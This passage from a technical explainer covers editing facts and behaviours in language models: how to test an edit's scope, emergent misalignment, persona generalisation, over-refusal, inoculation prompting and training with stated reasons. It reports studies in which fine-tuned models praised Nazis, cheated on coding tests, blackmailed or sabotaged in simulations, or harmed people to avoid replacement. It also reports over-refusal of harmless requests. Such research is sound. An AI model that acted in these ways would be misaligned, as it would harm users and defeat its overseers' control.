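JNO's rule for refusing edits checks whether the new answers can be written, but not whether the must-stay facts would remain unchanged. It would accept an edit that easily produced "Rome" for the Louvre but also made the model place the Orsay there. An editor can catch such errors by making the edit on a copy of the model and running the must-stay tests before releasing the edited model. For refused edits, Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest writing only the edited fact, without its neighbours, or storing it outside the model and adding it to the prompt when a question requires it.

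The method also depends on well-chosen lists of neighbours. When the experimenters replaced 30% of the listed neighbours with ones from other edits, the two must-stay scores fell to 63.9% and 53.5%. No finite list can guarantee that everything else stays as it was, because two changes to the weights can have the same effect on every listed fact and still differ on an unlisted one.

### Neighbours inside the model

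A tester would like to know in advance which unlisted beliefs an edit is likely to disturb. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the answer in gradients. The gradient for a fact is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make its answer more likely. For two facts *x* and *y*, with questions *q* and answers *a*, they computed

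GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*a*<sub>*x*</sub> | *q*<sub>*x*</sub>), ∇*P*(*a*<sub>*y*</sub> | *q*<sub>*y*</sub>))

On GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, edits spread better to facts whose gradients were similar to those of the edited fact, with correlations of up to 0.85. But facts can have similar gradients without a sensible logical connection. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar. In a bilingual English and Chinese model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost no similarity, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other.

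Gradient similarity did not predict damage, however. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler measure. They took the model's internal state at the last token of each subject's name, in the last of the layers that seem to store facts, and computed the cosine similarity between the states for two facts. They tested this on 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact in each of three models, with five editing methods. The rank correlation between similarity and the change in the unedited fact's log probability was between 0.70 and 0.85, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 for gradient similarity.

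The true correlations may be lower, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of damage, which tends to raise correlations. For another measure of damage, their main results show correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 on Llama 3, but their layer-by-layer analysis shows only 0.62 to 0.71. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. Still, the finding agrees with the algebra of ROME, where a correction affects every other key in proportion to that key's overlap with a single vector.

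Baser and colleagues then mapped the similarities among 11,427 facts. One cluster in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links connect facts about different subjects. The actress Kate Winslet's British citizenship had close links to 1,257 other facts, most of which can't logically depend on it. An edit to the weights tends to affect whatever the model represents similarly, whether or not it is among the logical neighbours that a specification covers.

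A tester therefore needs both kinds of neighbour. The internal similarities show where damage is likely, and the specification determines whether a change there counts as damage. Baser and colleagues propose adding the edited fact's cluster to the knowledge that an editing method protects, but they haven't tested this. An editor would first have to remove the must-change facts from the cluster, or the method would protect their old answers.

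For the Louvre edit, a tester might draw must-stay questions from six groups:

| Group | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the Louvre | In what year did the museum open? | 1793 |
| Other things in Paris, with the edit mentioned first | The Louvre is in Rome. Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris |
| Similar names | Which city is the Louvre–Rivoli metro station in? | Paris |
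| Facts about Rome | Which country is the Colosseum in? | Italy |
| Facts with similar internal states | whatever the similarity search finds | the same as before |
| Random facts | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100°C |

If 300 random questions from one group show no changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the edit changed fewer than about 1% of the answers in that group. Each group needs its own figure, because the average over all six could be low even if the edit seriously damaged the answers about the Louvre.

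## Specifying the scope of a change in behaviour

Suppose a company's general-purpose chatbot tells an elderly woman to take more sleeping tablets than is safe at her age. To stop this from happening again, the company writes a one-line behavioural patch: "Don't give drug doses."

Editing one factual belief forces changes in others because the beliefs can't all be true together. If the Louvre is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the Louvre can't be in France. Behaviours don't conflict in this way. A chatbot that refuses to give a dose for sleeping tablets but gives one for blood pressure tablets may be arbitrary, but it doesn't contradict itself. The editor therefore can't work out from logic alone how far a change in behaviour should extend, and has to specify its scope as a class of situations.

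### A rule, a principle or a character

The company's line could be a rule to follow as written. It could be an example of a principle, such as "don't make medical decisions for patients you can't examine". Or it could be a sign of character, since an assistant that won't give doses is presumably a cautious one. These readings agree about the woman with the sleeping tablets but about little else:

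| Situation | Rule | Principle | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks how many sleeping tablets to take | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| A hospital nurse wants an infusion rate checked | refuses | answers | probably refuses |
| A novelist asks what dose would make a character drowsy | refuses | answers, since there is no patient | probably refuses |
| A dog owner asks how much worming medicine to give | refuses, if a dog's medicine counts as a drug | refuses | refuses |
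| A man asks whether to stop taking his antidepressants | answers as before, since he didn't ask for a dose | refuses | refuses |
| A driver asks how to jump-start a car | answers as before | answers as before | adds warnings, or refuses |

Suppose the company's reason for the patch is that the right dose depends on things the chatbot can't check, such as a patient's kidneys. Its lists might then be:

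- **Must change:** requests from the public for a dose to give themselves or someone in their care, in any wording or language. The chatbot now explains why it won't give a figure and suggests a pharmacist.
- **Must stay:** explanations of what a medicine does; emergency advice after an overdose; help for nurses on a hospital's own system, where the hospital has said that all users are clinical staff; help with novels in which characters take drugs.
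- **Open:** a user of the public site who says she is a nurse; a novelist who wants an exact figure; veterinary doses.

The chatbot's medical knowledge also belongs on the must-stay list. On the hospital's system, the chatbot should still detect a prescription that is ten times too strong. Removing the model's knowledge of doses with one of the methods described earlier would stop the unwanted answers but also remove this safeguard.

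### What closest worlds can settle

Closest-world reasoning helps with the facts behind these entries. To decide about dogs, the editor can ask what would happen if the chatbot refused. If the dose is still printed on the box, the owner would probably read it there, so a refusal would do little harm.

The principle "change as little as possible" is much less help in choosing the scope. The smallest change that would have kept the chatbot from harming the woman is to make it refuse her exact question and do everything else as before. In the Louvre example, such a small change left a contradiction that forced further changes, but nothing forces them here. The principle therefore always favours the narrowest patch, which wouldn't prevent the next accident.

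The editor could instead ask what the company would have written if it had thought about dogs. This question often has an answer, because the editor can hold the company's reasons fixed. But if the company has no view about dogs, a world where it exempts them may be just as close to the actual one as a world where it doesn't, so somebody has to decide whether to exempt them.

### Changing a code of rules

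Lawmakers face the same choice when they repeal a law, and the AGM theory of belief change grew partly out of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alchourrón and Makinson had studied changes in legal codes before they worked with Gärdenfors on beliefs. One such change was derogation, which removes a norm along with whatever part of the code implies it.

Suppose the chatbot follows a code with two rules:

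1. Answer questions about medicines in full.
2. A full answer about a medicine includes the dose.

Together, the two rules require the chatbot to give doses, so repealing that requirement means giving up at least one of them. Without the first rule, the chatbot may become vague about side effects. Without the second, it may leave out the dose when a nurse needs it. The same choice arose in contraction, with the beliefs that imply that the Louvre is in France. But a lawmaker can also keep both rules and add an exception for members of the public, which limits the change to a stated class of situations.

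Maranhão et al. (2022) survey this use of AGM and its critics, and combine it with input/output logic. In that logic, a norm isn't a sentence that is true or false. It is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning "if *a* is the case, do *x*". In the simplest version, the obligations that a code *N* creates in a situation *A* are

out(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*)))

where *N*(…) collects the *x* of every pair whose condition is met. Changing the code and working out what it requires are then separate steps.

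Maranhão et al. also distinguish regulative rules, which say what to do, from constitutive rules, which say what counts as what. The chatbot's first rule is regulative and its second is constitutive. The dispute over worming tablets is partly about a constitutive rule, because it depends on whether a dog's medicine counts as a drug. An editor can settle that question with a definition, without changing the prohibition.

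### Storing the condition outside the model

A model's habits are spread through its weights rather than written down like a legal code. Two systems from 2022 dealt with this by storing each patch outside the original model, along with a way of deciding when the patch applies.

One was SERAC, the system by Mitchell and colleagues. Its classifier decides whether any stored edit covers a question and, if one does, a second model answers. On edits to a chatbot's opinions, such as the one about vaccines, SERAC scored 0.99 out of 1 for success and left other topics unchanged, while the other methods scored about 0.5 for success. But the other topics were easy to tell apart from the edited ones. For example, one test of an edit about singing in the shower asked about the end of *Game of Thrones*.

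SERAC's weak point on harder factual questions was judging which ones fell within an edit's scope. The classifier recognised 98.5% of easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of hard ones. The second model, given the right edit, answered 98.7% of those hard questions correctly. In a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly excluded only 71% of the hard out-of-scope claims. A question about a dog's medicine would be a hard case for the dose patch.

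The other system let developers state the condition in words. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote patches in the form "if *c*, then *q*". One was "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", which should apply to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb" but not to a report of a real bomb in a restaurant. One part of the system estimates the probability *g*(*x*, *c*) that the condition is true of an input *x*. Another part, *I*, works out the answer given *q*. The system then blends this with the original model's answer *f*(*x*):

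*g*(*x*, *c*) · *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] · *f*(*x*)

Murty and colleagues tried this on a small model that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. In one constructed test, the model gave the right label whenever a patch applied and never changed its answer when the patch didn't apply. When they instead pasted the patch in front of the review, the model gave the right label 69% of the time and changed 36% of the answers that should have stayed the same. On real reviews by customers who liked the food but not the service, or the reverse, the patches raised accuracy from 52% to 80% and left 99.4% of answers unchanged where they didn't apply.

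Both systems apply only the most relevant patch. That could be dangerous if a user says her husband has swallowed a whole packet of tablets and asks whether he can take his evening dose, because a patch about doses might be applied instead of one about emergencies. The editor should write the exception for emergencies into the dose patch's condition.

More recent methods usually put the condition into the training data, often as a system prompt, which is the text a developer places before a conversation. Training then changes the weights, and the editor has to check whether the new behaviour appears only when the condition is met.

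### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves in many unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for Python code, wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

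In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than training on obviously wrong advice.

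Rates of misaligned answers outside the training subject vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers on other subjects were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports over 40% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with the highest rates mostly on questions about safety and harm. But *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reports only 7.2% for a Qwen2.5 model of similar size trained on bad medical advice. The studies used different questions and training settings, so none of these figures is a general rate.

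In terms of the drug-dose table, these models seem to have treated their training as evidence about their character. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a feature associated with toxic characters that was active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the trained models.

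Harmless training data can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. An editor therefore can't rule out unintended spread by checking that each training example is harmless.

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues show that misalignment that seems to have been removed can still appear under certain prompts. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. When they instead trained on the insecure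 code first and the ordinary conversations afterwards, 10,000 conversations reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

The extra training narrowed the scope of the bad behaviour without fully removing it. A tester has to include questions that resemble the training data in format as well as subject.

### Why some behaviours stay in one context

In 2026 OpenAI reported that creature metaphors it had rewarded under a "nerdy" persona had spread, so that its chatbot mentioned goblins in other conversations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain why some habits spread like this and others don't. They trained two models to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' mistakes, or cheating on coding tests. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which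 gave 120 trained models. They then measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody tells it otherwise, and that this persona influences all its other roles. Training under a prompt close to the default changes what every role shares, while training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes that one role.

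To test this, they measured before training how far each prompt moved the model's internal states from their default. Prompts that moved them further tended to produce narrower behaviour after training, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the distance directly, in one case by first training the model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default. When the model later learned to cheat under that prompt, the cheating spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 percentage points to about zero.

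This is awkward for the dose patch, because most companies' chatbots run under prompts close to the default. Zhao and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the model's answers change under a reference prompt *s*<sub>ref</sub>:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>task</sub>(θ) + E<sub>*x*</sub>[KL(*f*₀(· | *s*<sub>ref</sub>, *x*) ‖ *f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *s*<sub>ref</sub>, *x*))]

Here *f*₀ is the model before training and *f*<sub>θ</sub> the model being trained. They trained under "You are a helpful assistant" and used the absence of any system prompt as the reference. These are the rates of each behaviour:

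| Model and behaviour | No penalty: training prompt | No penalty: other prompts | Penalty: training prompt | Penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56% | 39% | 61% | 5% |
| Qwen, cheating | 69% | 70% | 74% | 11% |
| Llama, goblins | 60% | 51% | 64% | 6% |
| Llama, cheating | 88% | 87% | 87% | 25% |

The penalty kept most of the behaviour within the intended context, although it worked less well for Llama's cheating. An editor might train the dose patch under the public site's prompt and use the hospital's prompt as the reference. Zhao and colleagues tested only contexts stated in a fixed system prompt, so their results don't cover a user who mentions halfway through a conversation that she is a nurse.

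### Predicting the spread between subjects

A study from November 2026 suggests that an editor can sometimes predict how far a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or flatter users in one subject, then measured the same behaviour in others. If *p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate in the training subject and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate in another, then approximately

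Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>out</sub>) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*<sub>in</sub>)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For each pair of subjects, one line roughly fitted all five models.

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to 70%. If the slope β were 0.4 instead, it would rise only to about 50%.

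Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well, so models mostly moved along the same line. Changing which layers to train altered the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

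The line is less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit it. Predictions for such models explained a median of 94% of the variation in flattery but 67% in unsafe advice. In one pairing, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The study didn't cover refusals, so the editor of the dose patch would have to measure a new line, perhaps one from human medicine to veterinary medicine.

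### Refusing too much

Refusals learned in safety training can spread to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program on a computer. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found a related fault in Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to reject true claims about inventions if the wording matched a style in its training data. Almost any earlier conversation made the fault less common, even one containing ten examples of the wrong rejections. Over-refusal tests should therefore include the first message of a new conversation, where a fault like this is easiest to see.

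Loos and Eberle's experiments suggest one way refusals could spread. They trained models to refuse harmless requests, then looked for where this behaviour was stored. As a model reads a prompt, it saves intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes the answer. When Loos and Eberle gave a model without this refusal training the trained model's saved results for the prompt, it refused as well. Giving the trained model the other model's saved results mostly removed the refusals.

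Across the behaviours they tested, much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the system prompt and the markers around the user's message. If every training example for the dose patch ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever those tokens appear, including in conversations about other subjects. The editor should include must-stay examples under the same system prompt, such as the chatbot explaining side effects or helping with a novel.

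### Stating the context during training

Another way to limit the spread is inoculation prompting, which means requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving the request out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The idea is that the instruction already prompts the model to answer in Spanish, so training does less to change its general habits.

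The same approach greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked, and so did a description of the faulty code, but a similar text that didn't mention the fault had no such effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that small changes in wording can matter too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers.

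The behaviour can still return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs. Putting that instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour. In another test, the training data presented insecure code as teaching material. The model then almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it did so 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a similar classroom explanation.

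Inoculation also did worse than Zhao and colleagues' penalty in a test with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. Ordinary training led Qwen3-4B to cheat on 42% to 55% of coding problems, depending on the system prompt. The model cheated on 23% to 45% with inoculation and on at most 0.2% with the penalty.

### Stating the reasons

An editor can also teach the model the reason for a patch. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. One set explained certain tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American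 positions on politics.

The reason given for the dose patch could similarly affect where it spreads. If the reason is that the chatbot can't examine patients, the patch might spread to questions about stopping antidepressants but not to the case of the nurse. If the reason is that the company fears lawsuits, the patch might spread to questions about tax and employment law.

Including reasons in the training examples also helped in more serious tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

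An even more efficient dataset contained no such temptations, only conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

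Li and colleagues got similar results by having models read about their principles before training them on examples. In simulated office work where a model could cause harm to avoid being replaced, this reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples that included the assistant's reasoning, without the reading, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

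They also compared three versions of the principles: five bare rules, the same rules with explanations, and the same rules with many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the dose patch, the company should therefore write down why it doesn't want the chatbot to give doses, and add a subrule for any case it has already decided, such as the nurse on the hospital's system.
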